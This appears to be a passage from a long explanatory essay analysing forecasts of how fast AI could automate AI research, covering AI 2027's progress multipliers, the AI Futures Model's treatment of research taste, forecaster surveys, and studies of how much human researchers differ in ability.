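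AI 2027 calls it surprising that the two estimates, 26 and 24, were so close, and settles on 25. The agreement is weaker evidence about taste than it looks, since both figures include a factor of 2.5 from the same survey. Without it, both come to about 10. AI 2027 also applies the diversity penalty to only one estimate, leaving out the one from interviews. The interviewees had imagined copies of every employee, with all their differences, whereas SARs would mostly be copies of one another. Applying the penalty to the interview estimate too would cut it to about 12.

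The interviewees disagreed about the value of taste. Forethought asked each of them how much the experimental part of a project would speed up if the experiments were better designed. Two put the gain at 15 percent or less, two others put it between twofold and fivefold, and the fifth gave no number. One argued that many people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose. Another thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so an AI that picked more of those would gain a lot. When the interviewees estimated such gains separately, the products averaged about 14, while their overall estimates averaged 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland saw the same pattern when the product of their own list came to 417. The separate gains may overlap, or people may hesitate to name a very large total.

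The forecast dates don't reflect any of this uncertainty because the simulation treats the multipliers as exact, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list as a limitation. At the low end of their interval, with multipliers of 8 for the SAR and 80 for the SIAR, the 19 years of human-only work would take 11 months. At the high end, it would take under three weeks.

### Above the best human

Beyond the SAR, the multiplier rises only through taste. Coding is already so abundant that more of it would add little, so Kokotajlo and Lifland use only the part of the survey about experiment selection, which gives a factor of 3.25 between a company's best and median researchers. An SIAR is two such steps above the best human. Squaring 3.25 gives a little over 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. For ASI, they estimate another 1.25 tenfold jumps, or a factor of 18, but cut this to 8 to allow for diminishing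 returns, which gives a multiplier of 2,000.

AI 2027 gets the last eightyfold increase in its multiplier by extrapolating differences in research taste among people to AIs unlike any that exist. This assumes that the best humans are at least 1,000-fold short of the limit in choosing experiments. If better judgment stopped helping at the level of the best human, and the multiplier stayed at 25, the last two gaps would take more than four and a half years instead of under six months.

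### The dispute over Amdahl's law

Kokotajlo and Lifland anticipated the objection from Amdahl's law. They answered that even if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time, an AI that is poor at carrying them out but extremely good at choosing them could more than double the pace of research, because each experiment would be worth more.

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, noted that building an AI model also involves collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and much else. He saw no reason to treat overall progress as the simple product of how well each part goes. He also expected AI to become good at selecting experiments well after it can implement them, too late to compensate for weaknesses in the earlier stages. He described speed-ups of 2,000-fold as "pricing to perfection".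 If a researcher works 2,000 hours a year and AI can speed up all but one of those hours, and can't make up for that hour elsewhere, the overall speed-up can't exceed 2,000-fold even if the other hours take no time.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that Newman had misread the milestones. An SAR has to match the best human researchers at whatever task would otherwise be the bottleneck, so each milestone is reached only when the AI's weakest relevant skill is good enough. A task that is hard to automate delays the SAR but cannot slow it down once it arrives. Newman accepted this in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) and withdrew the objection, though he said he might now expect the milestones to take longer to reach.

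This reply defends the multipliers but makes the estimate of human-only years harder to justify. Under the broad definition, the four years between superhuman coder and SAR have to cover every awkward task in developing an AI model, but Kokotajlo and Lifland do not go through those tasks in the cases behind that number. Lifland replied that he had given little thought to exactly which activities count. He expected this to matter less than Newman feared, because he thinks AI abilities will be fairly even across tasks and that taste carries over well between domains.

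Compute can't be increased by definition. In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Greenblatt said that the serious case against very high multipliers has to be about compute, and about whether better research can work around a shortage of it. He thought that much better taste and flawless implementation could make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful. He again extrapolated, guessing that the best employee of an AI company uses compute about ten times as well as the median one. An AI twice as far above the best employee as the best is above the median would then use compute 100 times as well as the best employee.

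Newman later tried to work out what the scenario's 2,500-fold speed-up for superintelligence would require. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* splits it into experiments that are ten times better chosen, five times as much learned from each, half as many ruined by bugs, and 25 times less compute per experiment. Choosing and learning are taste as the takeoff models define it, and together they give a factor of 50. The largest factor is the saving in compute, which depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Newman considered any one of the four remarkable. He still found the multipliers hard to believe, but conceded that his intuition might be wrong.

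### What forecasters expected in 2025

Later in 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey with a less ambitious question. They recruited eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters, who had earned that title through unusually accurate predictions on general subjects. Respondents estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration of AI progress.

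The median AI expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 percent. The question covers hardware as well as software, so the answers don't translate directly into a progress multiplier. But if half of progress comes from software and hardware keeps growing at its old pace, a threefold acceleration requires software to improve five times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland assign that speed to the superhuman coder, and the forecasters were asked whether about that speed would last for two years. Both groups thought faster growth in physical compute was unlikely and saw improvements made after the main training run as the likeliest source of acceleration.

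METR also asked how particular evidence would change the forecasts. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18 percent, while the experts' would barely change, to 20.5 percent. A superhuman score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take a person about a day, would have little effect on either group's forecast, since many participants already expected it by 2027. The experts put the chance of a threefold acceleration above 50 percent only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and even then some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

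These medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, some of whom differed by several orders of magnitude on individual questions. METR calls the medians only suggestive, and some participants seem to have interpreted the definition of a threefold acceleration differently than the organisers intended. Still, the conditional answers show that a superhuman score on coding tasks would have done little to persuade these forecasters. One objected that RE-Bench seems to capture little of the novelty and open-ended planning that a large acceleration of AI research would need.

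## The AI Futures Model: taste that grows with AI capability

For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a progress multiplier for each milestone and interpolated between them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (late December 2025) calculates the multiplier instead. In this model, AI's research taste and coding ability both rise smoothly with effective compute, and together they set the speed of research at every moment. Compute also keeps growing during takeoff, whereas the AI 2027 takeoff forecast held it fixed.

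The forecast's three stages end with the Automated Coder, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and superintelligence, respectively. The same equations apply throughout, and each new stage marks the point where a different part of them starts to matter most. The requirements for an SAR are lower in this model than in AI 2027, where it had to outnumber and outpace the company's best people thirtyfold. Here it only has to do all the coding and, with 1 percent of the company's compute, match the taste of a staff in which everyone is as good as the best researcher.

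### From coding labour to research effort

The model starts from effective compute (E). The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve in E and reaches 100 percent at the Automated Coder milestone. The model uses METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, only to estimate how much effective compute this milestone takes. The forecasters extrapolate the time horizons and guess how long a task an Automated Coder would have to handle.

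People keep doing the coding tasks that AI can't, and extra labour on one task makes up only slightly for a shortage on another. AI also keeps getting more efficient at tasks it has already taken over. The model combines human and AI work into a measure of coding labour, then takes roughly the square root because coders working in parallel get in one another's way. A hundred times as many coders therefore count as about ten times as much labour.

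Experiment throughput (X) combines this labour, L, with experiment compute, C:

X = (a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is the company's experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, since extra chips also bring diminishing returns. The weight a sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ sets how easily one can substitute for the other. Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution function. If ρ is 0, enough of either input can make up for any shortage of the other. If ρ is negative, a fixed supply of one input caps output, however much the company has of the other.

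Lifland's median for ρ is about −0.15. According to METR, he avoided 0 because unlimited compute would then give unlimited progress even with a fixed amount of labour, which he finds implausible. Kwa finds this less implausible, and thinks the choice has little effect on when AI automates research because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold before then.

The ceiling on gains from coding labour matters more after that point. In the AXRP interview, Lifland recalled that unlimited coding labour would speed up software progress something like 15-fold in the model. If today's L and C both count as 1, a weight of about 0.66 on compute gives that ceiling. 100 times as many coders would only double throughput, and 10,000 times as many would raise it 3.5-fold. With a tenth of the experiment compute, throughput falls to about 36 percent, close to the 40 percent Kokotajlo and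 Lifland had guessed for AI 2027. The ceiling is very uncertain, with a 90 percent interval from 2 to 201.

Taste then multiplies X to give research effort, which enters the standard equation and so raises S and E. Because E determines both how much coding AI can do and how good its taste is, better software increases research effort through both coding and taste. The coding feedback weakens as L runs into the ceiling. X puts no such ceiling on taste, which is why Lifland expects a very fast takeoff, if one happens, to come mostly from taste.

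### Human and AI taste on one scale

In the model, human research taste follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and a 99.9th percentile of 3.70, a figure from a small survey. The 99.9th percentile of a bell curve is about 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by 3.70^(1/3.09), or about 1.53.

The model places AI on the same scale. Each doubling of effective compute (E) moves it up by a fixed number of standard deviations, called the taste slope, and each standard deviation again multiplies taste by 1.53. With a slope of 1, an AI whose taste multiplier starts at 1 would reach 1.53 after one doubling and 2.33 after two. In general, AI taste grows as E^m, where the taste exponent m is the taste slope times log₂ 1.53, or about 0.61 times the slope.

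A company's taste is the average over its whole research staff, after AI has replaced everyone whose taste is worse than its own. The effect of this rule is easiest to see in numbers, which follow from the lognormal distribution with the 3.70 figure:

| AI's position among human researchers | AI's taste | Company's average taste |
|---|---|---|
| No useful AI taste | | 1.09 |
| One standard deviation below the median | 0.65 | 1.11 |
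| Median | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| One standard deviation above the median | 1.53 | 1.59 |
| Two standard deviations above the median | 2.33 | 2.34 |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.70 | 3.70 |

The company's average taste starts above 1 because a few very good researchers pull it up. An AI with the taste of the median researcher raises the average by only about 12 percent, since it mostly replaces the work of people who were not contributing much. As the AI's taste improves from the median to the level of the best human, the company's taste triples. Near the top, a further gain in AI taste raises the company's taste by almost as much.

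So it matters how good AI's taste already is when coding becomes automatic. If it is still below the median researcher's, the company gets little from it until E has risen a good deal further. The AI Futures Project reports one check on this starting point. With Kokotajlo's parameters, AI taste reaches the median researcher's level in about May 2030, when AI has raised the company's coding labour (after the square root) about tenfold. He thought that sounded about right, but he was relying on intuition, because nobody had measured the taste of an AI that could multiply coding labour tenfold.

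### When better taste is enough by itself

If coding labour and all compute stay fixed after AI has overtaken all the company's researchers, X is constant and taste grows as S^m. The standard equation then makes the growth rate of S proportional to S^(m − β), so each doubling of software takes 2^(β − m) times as long as the one before. In a taste-only singularity, where m exceeds β, infinitely many doublings take a finite total time.

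In an illustration with β set to 1 for round numbers, a small difference in m has a large effect. With m at 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If the first takes a month, the infinite series takes 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 months. With m at 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and the tenth takes three and a half months. At a factor of 1.53 per standard deviation, m exceeds 1 only if AI gains more than about 1.6 standard deviations of taste for every doubling of effective compute. At that rate, an AI that started at the median would pass the best human in a company of a thousand after fewer than two doublings.

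The model's own values are far smaller. Lifland's medians are 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, so taste improves a little too slowly to keep up with the growing difficulty of research. The AI Futures Project describes the slowdown in doublings of taste instead of software. Taste doubles once software has doubled 1/m times, so each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. With the median values, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last.

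The 20 percent increase in the time for each doubling of taste corresponds to an increase of only 5 percent for each doubling of software, because one doubling of taste needs about four doublings of software. Ten doublings of software, a thousandfold improvement, take about 12.4 times as long as the first one. If the first took a month, the thousandfold gain would take about a year. The median case could therefore still produce an extremely fast takeoff without a taste-only singularity, depending on how fast software is improving when AI takes over.

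Growing compute makes the threshold matter even less. Once coding labour is abundant, throughput is roughly proportional to experiment compute raised to the power 0.65. At Lifland's median values, doubling all of a company's compute multiplies throughput by about 1.57 and taste by about 1.19. Together, these gains offset the slowdown from about 13 doublings of software. This helps explain why the new forecast puts less weight on extremely slow takeoffs than AI 2027 did, as well as less on extremely fast ones.

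The β of 0.315 corresponds to an r of about 3.2, much higher than the central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition that Forethought started from. The AI Futures Project calls its estimate fairly aggressive. It starts the simulation in the 2010s and chooses the β that best reproduces the progress that occurred. Part of the gap to other estimates probably comes from how the model measures research effort. Because it heavily discounts extra coders and chips, effort has grown more slowly than headcounts or budgets, so the same historical progress implies a higher return on each unit of effort. The two values of r therefore measure different things, and a reader can't combine β from one model with m from another.

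### Estimating the taste slope

If history constrains β reasonably well, the result depends on m, the product of two estimates. One is the spread in taste between median and best researchers, about which people inside AI companies at least have intuitions. The other is the taste slope, meaning how quickly AI moves through that spread as effective compute rises.

Nobody had a series of measurements of AI research taste, so the forecasters based their best guess for taste on how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on a variety of other metrics. The medians above imply that AI taste improves by about 0.41 standard deviations per doubling of effective compute, or 1.35 per tenfold increase. At that rate, AI would need about 200 times as much effective compute to go from median taste to the taste of the best human in a thousand.

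The estimate seems likely to be somewhat high, because the data on how fast AI crossed the human range come from abilities where it did cross that range or at least got well into it. These tend to be abilities that are easy to score and train on. Research taste is hard to score, although companies could still try to train for it in the ways Kokotajlo and Lifland proposed.

A separate guess came close to the same value. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute moves AI up by about 1.2 standard deviations within a human profession, though it adds that this is really "a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars". The estimate covers professional ability in general, not only taste, and excludes the gains from running more and faster copies of the AI. If it applied to taste, m would be about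 0.22.

Holding β at 0.315 and the spread at 3.70, different slopes give these results:

| Case | Standard deviations per tenfold effective compute | m | Length of each software doubling relative to the last | Length of each taste doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's guess applied to taste | 1.2 | 0.22 | 1.07 | 1.35 |
| AI Futures Model, median | 1.35 | 0.248 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
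| Threshold | 1.7 | 0.315 | 1 | 1 |
| As fast as AI 2027 | 3.5 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.7 |

A slope 27 percent steeper than in the median case would be enough for a taste-only singularity, and that difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either guess. With the slope unchanged, a wider human spread would also be enough if the best researcher were worth about 5.3 median researchers instead of 3.7. Matching AI 2027, however, would require a slope about 2.6 times as steep.

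AI 2027 never estimated how fast research taste improves as AI becomes more capable, but its guesses about how many years the work would take humans alone implied a rate. According to the AI Futures Project, most of the difference between the two takeoff forecasts comes from replacing that rate with one drawn from past AI progress. The shift to a slower takeoff therefore depends on an extrapolation from other abilities, though the guesses behind the earlier, faster forecast were weaker evidence.

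In the August 2026 AXRP interview, Lifland said the most important parameter behind a fast takeoff is how quickly taste improves with general capability, and that essentially nobody had studied it, at least publicly. He suggested testing how well AI systems predict the outcomes of experiments or come up with ideas.

### The forecast takeoff

The AI Futures Project varied all the parameters together in many simulations. With Lifland's values, 38 percent of the simulations have a taste-only singularity, and 17 percent have doublings of taste that shorten at least as steeply as in AI 2027. Each of the simulations goes on to a time from Automated Coder to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which Lifland then adjusts for what the model leaves out:

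| Automated Coder to ASI | Model with Lifland's parameters | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |
| Median | about 5 years | 2 years |

Some simulations go from SAR to ASI within months. In others the acceleration fades, and the company needs far more compute to reach ASI. Lifland's own distribution also has a long tail, with an 80th percentile of roughly ten years.

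The choice of starting milestone, which can shift the start by a year, also matters here. From the superhuman coder, a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, the model gives a 38 percent chance of reaching ASI as fast as AI 2027's median did. The share of simulations with a taste-only singularity is also 38 percent, but this is a coincidence, because some simulations without one are still fast due to growing compute and better coding.

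Lifland shortened the model's takeoff estimate for two reasons. The model leaves out AI-driven improvement in chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which could add a lot of compute within a year or so. It also assumes that companies keep doing their current kind of research, although a company with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to questions that need fewer experiments. He thinks errors he hasn't thought of would more likely make takeoff slower, but that these two considerations outweigh them. His adjustment is large in the middle of the distribution, where it raises the chance of a takeoff under three years by 17 percentage points, and small for the fastest cases, which depend on taste.

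Forethought gives about a 60 percent chance that software progress accelerates after its initial jump, compared with 38 percent in the AI Futures Model. But Forethought's condition includes running more copies of the AI, which the model's taste-only condition leaves out. The AI Futures Project also considers the number of parallel workers a much less natural unit than taste quality for measuring gains in ability, which makes sense given how little a hundredfold increase in coders adds to throughput.

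The time from Automated Coder to ASI is most sensitive to the taste slope. Several other parameters can also push it beyond six and a half years when set to pessimistic values:

- the spread between median and best researchers
- AI's taste when it becomes an Automated Coder
- the slowdown from having a tenth of the experiment compute
- the ceiling on gains from coding labour
- how fast software was improving in 2024
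- how far above an SAR an AI has to be before it outdoes the top experts in nearly every field

The last of these has little to do with AI research. The model translates research ability into general ability very roughly, so a forecast date for ASI includes a guess about how well skill in AI research carries over to everything else.

Short timelines are correlated with fast takeoffs in the simulations. Among those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35 percent have taste doublings that shorten faster than in AI 2027, about twice the share in all simulations. This is partly because the forecasters specified that coding and taste tend to improve quickly or slowly together. Kokotajlo isn't sure the correlation is right. He thinks takeoff might be extremely fast if automation takes longer to arrive, because companies will have accumulated much more compute by then.

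He also doesn't trust the model very much on timelines, and he trusts it even less on takeoff. He thinks disagreement about how to model takeoff matters more at this stage than evidence about any parameter. In spring 2026, the AI Futures Project revised its forecast and moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### Where the treatment of taste may fail

Averaging taste over the staff probably understates the influence of the people who set a company's direction. In a company of 1,000 researchers, replacing the best one with a median one lowers average taste by about a quarter of one percent. That figure would be right if all researchers chose their own experiments and had equal shares of the compute. But a research leader who decides which training methods the company pursues affects what hundreds of others work on, so replacing one could cause a far greater loss.

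The model's builders accept this criticism, and meant to replace the mean with some other way of combining people's taste but ran out of time. They expect a faithful version to be complicated, because it would have to track how much experiment compute each person and each AI controls. The flaw distorts Stage 2 much more than Stage 3, because once AI is better than every human, the model averages only the AI's own taste. Before then, the distortion could go in either direction. If a few excellent leaders already steer the company, raising everyone else to their level adds less than the table of averages suggests. If nobody has surveyed the leaders' real influence, the best human's taste may also have a value much higher than 3.70, which would make m larger.

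A more serious doubt is that the model has no data on ability far above the human range. It defines a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) as about 9.3 standard deviations above the median, a level roughly one person in 10^20 would reach. To define this level, the AI Futures Project imagines drawing unlimited researchers from the process that produced the real ones, as though from parallel Earths. Taste grows by a factor of 1.53 per standard deviation, so an SIAR's taste is 3.70³, or about 51, times the median researcher's. Nobody knows whether ideas 51 times as valuable exist.

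The builders reply that the exponential is an approximation, which they consider good around the human range. The full model puts a limit on taste, so growth in taste slows as AI approaches it. They also asked twelve people how much better researchers are at different points in the distribution. The answers fit a constant gain per standard deviation, since the gain was almost the same between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. They warn that the sample is tiny. Even a much larger survey could only support the curve up to the best human, and the interesting part of takeoff lies beyond that.

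How much this matters depends on where the curve flattens. With the median slope, AI needs about 38,000 times as much effective compute to go from the best human's taste to that of an SIAR. If the gain per standard deviation shrank by a fifth soon after the human range, m would fall from 0.248 to about 0.2, and each taste doubling would take almost 50 percent longer than the last instead of 20 percent longer. Much more of the progress would then have to come from compute growth, and many of the simulations that now have a singularity would no longer have one.

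The model also treats human and AI taste as substitutes, so whichever is better chooses the experiments. But their mistakes may differ. An AI that has read every published result could rule out experiments that somebody has already tried, while a person with years at the company may know which results are unlikely to hold up in the main training run. Together they might choose better than either would alone, in which case company taste rises earlier than the average suggests, perhaps while AI is still below the median. The builders acknowledge that the model omits this complementarity. It speeds up research before the SAR, but it would also keep people useful for longer, so the SAR may not arrive any sooner.

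Experiment throughput raises a similar problem. Its parameters come from questions about what human researchers would do with ten times the compute or with unlimited coding labour. A very good AI researcher might learn the same thing from much smaller experiments, and thousands of copies of one AI might coordinate better than thousands of people. The model's builders agree that AI workers should ideally have different penalties for working in parallel. Whether to count smaller experiments under throughput or taste is partly a matter of classification, but leaving them out of both makes takeoff look slower than it would be.

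Researchers learn which experiments are worth running by running experiments and seeing the results, and part of that knowledge goes out of date as the field moves to new methods and larger scales. In the AI Futures Model, however, taste depends only on effective compute, so an AI at a given level of E has the same taste whether its company has run a thousand experiments in the current regime or a million. If experience matters a lot, a shortage of experiment compute would limit taste as well as throughput, and taste could no longer grow on its own while compute stayed fixed. The taste-only singularity would then require the amount AI learns from each experiment to grow fast enough to offset both the growing difficulty of research and the loss of old knowledge.

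## How much human researchers differ, and what that says about AI

Both of the AI Futures Project's forecasts measure AI against the gap between ordinary and excellent human researchers. Each improvement an AI makes beyond the best human matters a lot if that gap is large. If it is small, a fast takeoff has to come from something other than taste, mainly compute. The estimates of the gap come from two surveys, with eight and twelve respondents.

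### The two surveys

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They published only a paraphrase of the question, which asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The answers gave medians of 6.25 overall and 3.25 for research taste alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 for the overall figure before seeing any answers.

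The two forecasters did not publish the individual answers, so an outsider can't tell whether the eight people roughly agreed or ranged from 2 to 50. Forethought's five interviewees answered a similar question about better-designed experiments, and their answers ranged from 15 percent or less to fivefold. The eight respondents were friends of the forecasters and may share their outlook. They also had to imagine a company made up entirely of its best researcher's equals, because nobody has ever worked at one. In such a company many people might have the same good idea at the same time, which would make the survey a poor guide to what one excellent researcher adds to an ordinary team.

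For the AI Futures Model, twelve people compared how much value median, 90th-percentile and top researchers get from the experiments they select. The model's figure of 3.70 for the best researcher in a thousand has the same weakness as the earlier 3.25, because both rest on a few people's impressions of their colleagues.

The estimate also depends on how many people the AI Futures Project assumes the "top" researcher is the best of. It tried both 1,000 and 100 when checking the shape of its bell curve. The best of 1,000 stands about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and the best of 100 only about 2.3. If respondents were thinking of the best person among 100 colleagues, the same 3.70 implies a gain of 1.75 per standard deviation instead of 1.53. With the model's other median values unchanged, the taste exponent m rises from 0.248 to 0.33, just above the difficulty exponent β of 0.315,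 and the median case becomes a taste-only singularity.

Kokotajlo and Lifland asked about speed directly, but people estimating gains in research tend to think of speed even when asked about value. In METR's (2026) survey of people's own use of AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but put the change in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR suspects that even the answers about value often reflect speed, which would make them too high.

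### What records of scientific output measure

There is far more data on scientists in general, but none of it measures taste. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of authors listed in an index of chemistry journals and in a history of physics. The number of authors with n papers fell roughly as 1/n², so for every 100 authors with one paper there were about 25 with two and 11 with three. This pattern, known as Lotka's law, only describes how much people publish. Thirty minor papers count thirty times as much as one great one, and a chemist who left the field after her thesis counts as unproductive however good her judgment was.

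In 1957 William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, found that the logarithm of publication rates in research laboratories followed a bell curve, and that some people published at least fifty times as fast as others. He argued that these differences arise because producing a paper takes several skills whose effects multiply. He listed eight: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write up, writing well enough, learning from criticism, submitting the paper and persisting with revisions. Someone 50 percent better than a colleague at each of them would publish 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much.

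Three of Shockley's eight skills (finding the problem, recognising the result and knowing when to stop) are research taste as the takeoff models define it. Being 50 percent better at only those three multiplies output by 3.4, close to both survey figures. The match is a coincidence, because Shockley chose 50 percent as an illustration, but it shows how a researcher could be worth several median ones without being extraordinary at anything. Shockley did not measure the skills, but inferred from the shape of the curve that they multiply. Any process that multiplies many independent factors produces that shape, and some of the factors could be luck or a laboratory's budget.

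Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), tried to separate luck from ability using the publication records of scientists in seven disciplines. They measured each paper's impact by its citations over its first ten years. A scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. But a model that drew every paper's impact from the same distribution did not fit the data, because the highest-impact papers came from scientists whose other papers also did well.

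They therefore wrote a paper's impact as a product:

impact = Q × p

Each scientist has one Q for a whole career, while p is drawn at random for each paper. In the fitted model, the logarithm of Q has a variance of 0.21 and the logarithm of p a variance of 0.93, so luck accounts for about 82 percent of the variation between single papers. One standard deviation of ability multiplies citations by e^√0.21, or 1.58, and the best scientist in a thousand has a Q about 4.1 times the median. The AI Futures Model's corresponding figures for taste are 1.53 and 3.70. This similarity is probably the best evidence that the small survey got the order of magnitude right.

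Q is not a measure of taste, however. Sinatra and colleagues assume that scientists pick projects at random from the same pool and differ in what they make of them, so their model treats the choice of problem as luck. Someone who regularly picked better problems would still end up with a higher Q, but so would someone with a famous supervisor or a larger laboratory, because the fit doesn't distinguish between the reasons a person's papers do well.

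*Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) applied the same method to 28 kinds of career in science, film, music and books. Luck outweighed ability in all of them, but only slightly. In the sciences, its share ranged from 52 percent in theoretical computer science to 56 percent in space science. Michael Curtiz, who directed *Casablanca*, has a Q of 4.8, against 1,719 for Christopher Nolan, because none of Curtiz's other films came close to it by this measure. The gap between 82 percent and about half, from nearly the same method, suggests that the split between luck and ability depends a good deal on which careers are in the data.

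Even the part credited to ability is open to dispute. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) starts from a model in which authors cite a few papers at random and copy some of those papers' references, so highly cited papers gain more citations whatever their quality. The original version could not reproduce the pattern Sinatra and colleagues found, but an upgraded version can, without assuming any hidden talent. Citations alone may not be enough to determine how much scientists differ in ability.

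### Why pay can differ more than skill

Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite the very high pay of top AI researchers as evidence that researchers differ greatly. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that superstars earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues at the leading companies, and perhaps more than a hundred times as much as an average AI postdoc. A postdoc earns roughly $50,000 a year and a star over $30 million. But the paper argues that such gaps would appear even if the stars were only slightly better.

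The economist Sherwin Rosen argued that small differences in ability produce large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a very large market and several lesser workers can't replace one better worker. AI research meets both conditions. One improvement to a model reaches everyone who uses it, and a company with a fixed number of chips can't make up for weaker judgment by hiring more people to run experiments.

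In Epoch AI's example, a company can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher gets insights from two of them, and a superstar from three. Suppose each insight is worth $10 million to the company, and it can hire as many very good researchers as it likes for $1 million each. A second very good researcher would mostly find the same two insights. The superstar finds one more, so the company could pay the superstar up to $11 million for being only 1.5 times as good.

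Companies that believe they are in a race would bid even higher. Star researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that a competitor hasn't run, and many of them manage teams. Shockley found the reverse pattern in 1950s laboratories, where a researcher had to raise output by 30 to 50 percent to earn 10 percent more. The relation between pay and output evidently depends on the labour market, so a forecaster can't infer from salaries whether the best researcher is worth 1.5 median ones or 15.

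Epoch AI argues that if a hundredfold pay gap reflected a hundredfold gap in quality, simulating a top researcher would speed up research far more than simulating an average one. If most of the pay gap comes from the superstar effect, the advantage is much smaller. Epoch AI doubts that this matters much to people who already expect an explosion in AI progress, but the difference ought to matter to people whose forecasts depend on research taste.

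### If half the spread is luck

The surveys are about ability, but people judge their colleagues' ability from results, which also depend on luck. Luck averages out over many projects. Sinatra and colleagues found a variance of 0.93 for luck and 0.21 for ability, so the two contribute equally to a person's average after between four and five papers (0.93 / 4.4 = 0.21). A researcher's reputation at an AI company may be based on fewer big results than that, so the case where half the measured spread is luck is worth working out.

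Half the spread here means half the variance of the logarithm of taste. The standard deviation then shrinks by a factor of √2, so the researcher with the best real taste in a thousand is worth 3.70^(1/√2), or 2.5, median researchers. The researcher with the best track record is worth less on average, because luck contributed to that record. If their results look 3.70 times as good as the median researcher's, their real taste is on average about √3.70, or 1.9, times the median.

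The table shows the effect in the AI Futures Model with its median values otherwise unchanged, including the alternative assumption about group size.

| Reading of the survey's 3.70 | Taste gain per standard deviation | m | Length of each taste doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000, no luck (the model's reading) | 1.53 | 0.248 | 1.20 |
| Best of 1,000, half luck | 1.35 | 0.176 | 1.73 |
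| Best of 1,000, 82 percent luck | 1.20 | 0.107 | 3.9 |
| Best of 100, no luck | 1.75 | 0.330 | 0.97 |
| Best of 100, half luck | 1.49 | 0.233 | 1.27 |

If half the spread is luck, a taste-only singularity would require AI taste to improve about 1.8 times as fast as the model's median, instead of 1.27 times. The row for 82 percent is an extreme case, because it treats colleagues as if they judged one another on a single project. In the last row the two corrections nearly cancel, so the result is close to the published one. This match doesn't support the published value, because nobody has measured either correction for AI researchers.

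In AI 2027, the same discount lowers the factor for raising every researcher to the level of the best from 2.5 to 1.9, which reduces the superhuman AI researcher's progress multiplier from 25 to about 19. The factor for experiment selection falls from 3.25 to 2.3. Its square falls from about 10 to 5.3, so the superintelligent AI researcher's multiplier falls from 250 to about 100. If getting from the first milestone to the second still requires 19 years of human-only work, it takes about half a year instead of 0.3 years. The forecast is slower but still extremely fast, because most of its multiplier comes from the AIs' speed and number.

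### Seniority and larger compute budgets

Experience seems to explain little of the gap. Sinatra and colleagues found that scientists earn more citations in mid-career because they publish more, while their Q stays flat. If taste behaves like Q, a senior researcher's judgment isn't much better than it was ten years earlier.

Seniority brings resources, though, which are easy to mistake for skill. In US biomedical research from 1985 to 2015, Katz and Matter (2017) found that funding strongly predicted the usual measures of output, and that investigators who started near the top of the funding ranks tended to stay there. An AI company that gives more chips to people with a good record would produce the same pattern. If the AI Futures Model's exponent of 0.65 on experiment compute also holds for individuals, a researcher with 7.5 times as many chips as a colleague would make 3.70 times as much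 progress with the same taste.

Kokotajlo and Lifland specify a fixed compute budget in their hypothetical, so a careful respondent would have tried to correct for differences in compute, which is hard to do from memory. The old dispute over whether a small elite drives science has the same problem of separating ability from other advantages. The blog Nintil recounts how, in 1972, Cole and Cole looked at the work cited in the most-cited paper of each of 84 physicists, to see whether important research builds mainly on other elite research. Physicists at famous departments may cite one another because they are better, but they also have more money and students and are better known.

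### Past the best human

In the twelve-person survey, the gain per standard deviation stays roughly constant up to the best researcher, whether that person is one of 1,000 or one of 100. The survey has no data beyond that point because there are no better researchers to ask about.

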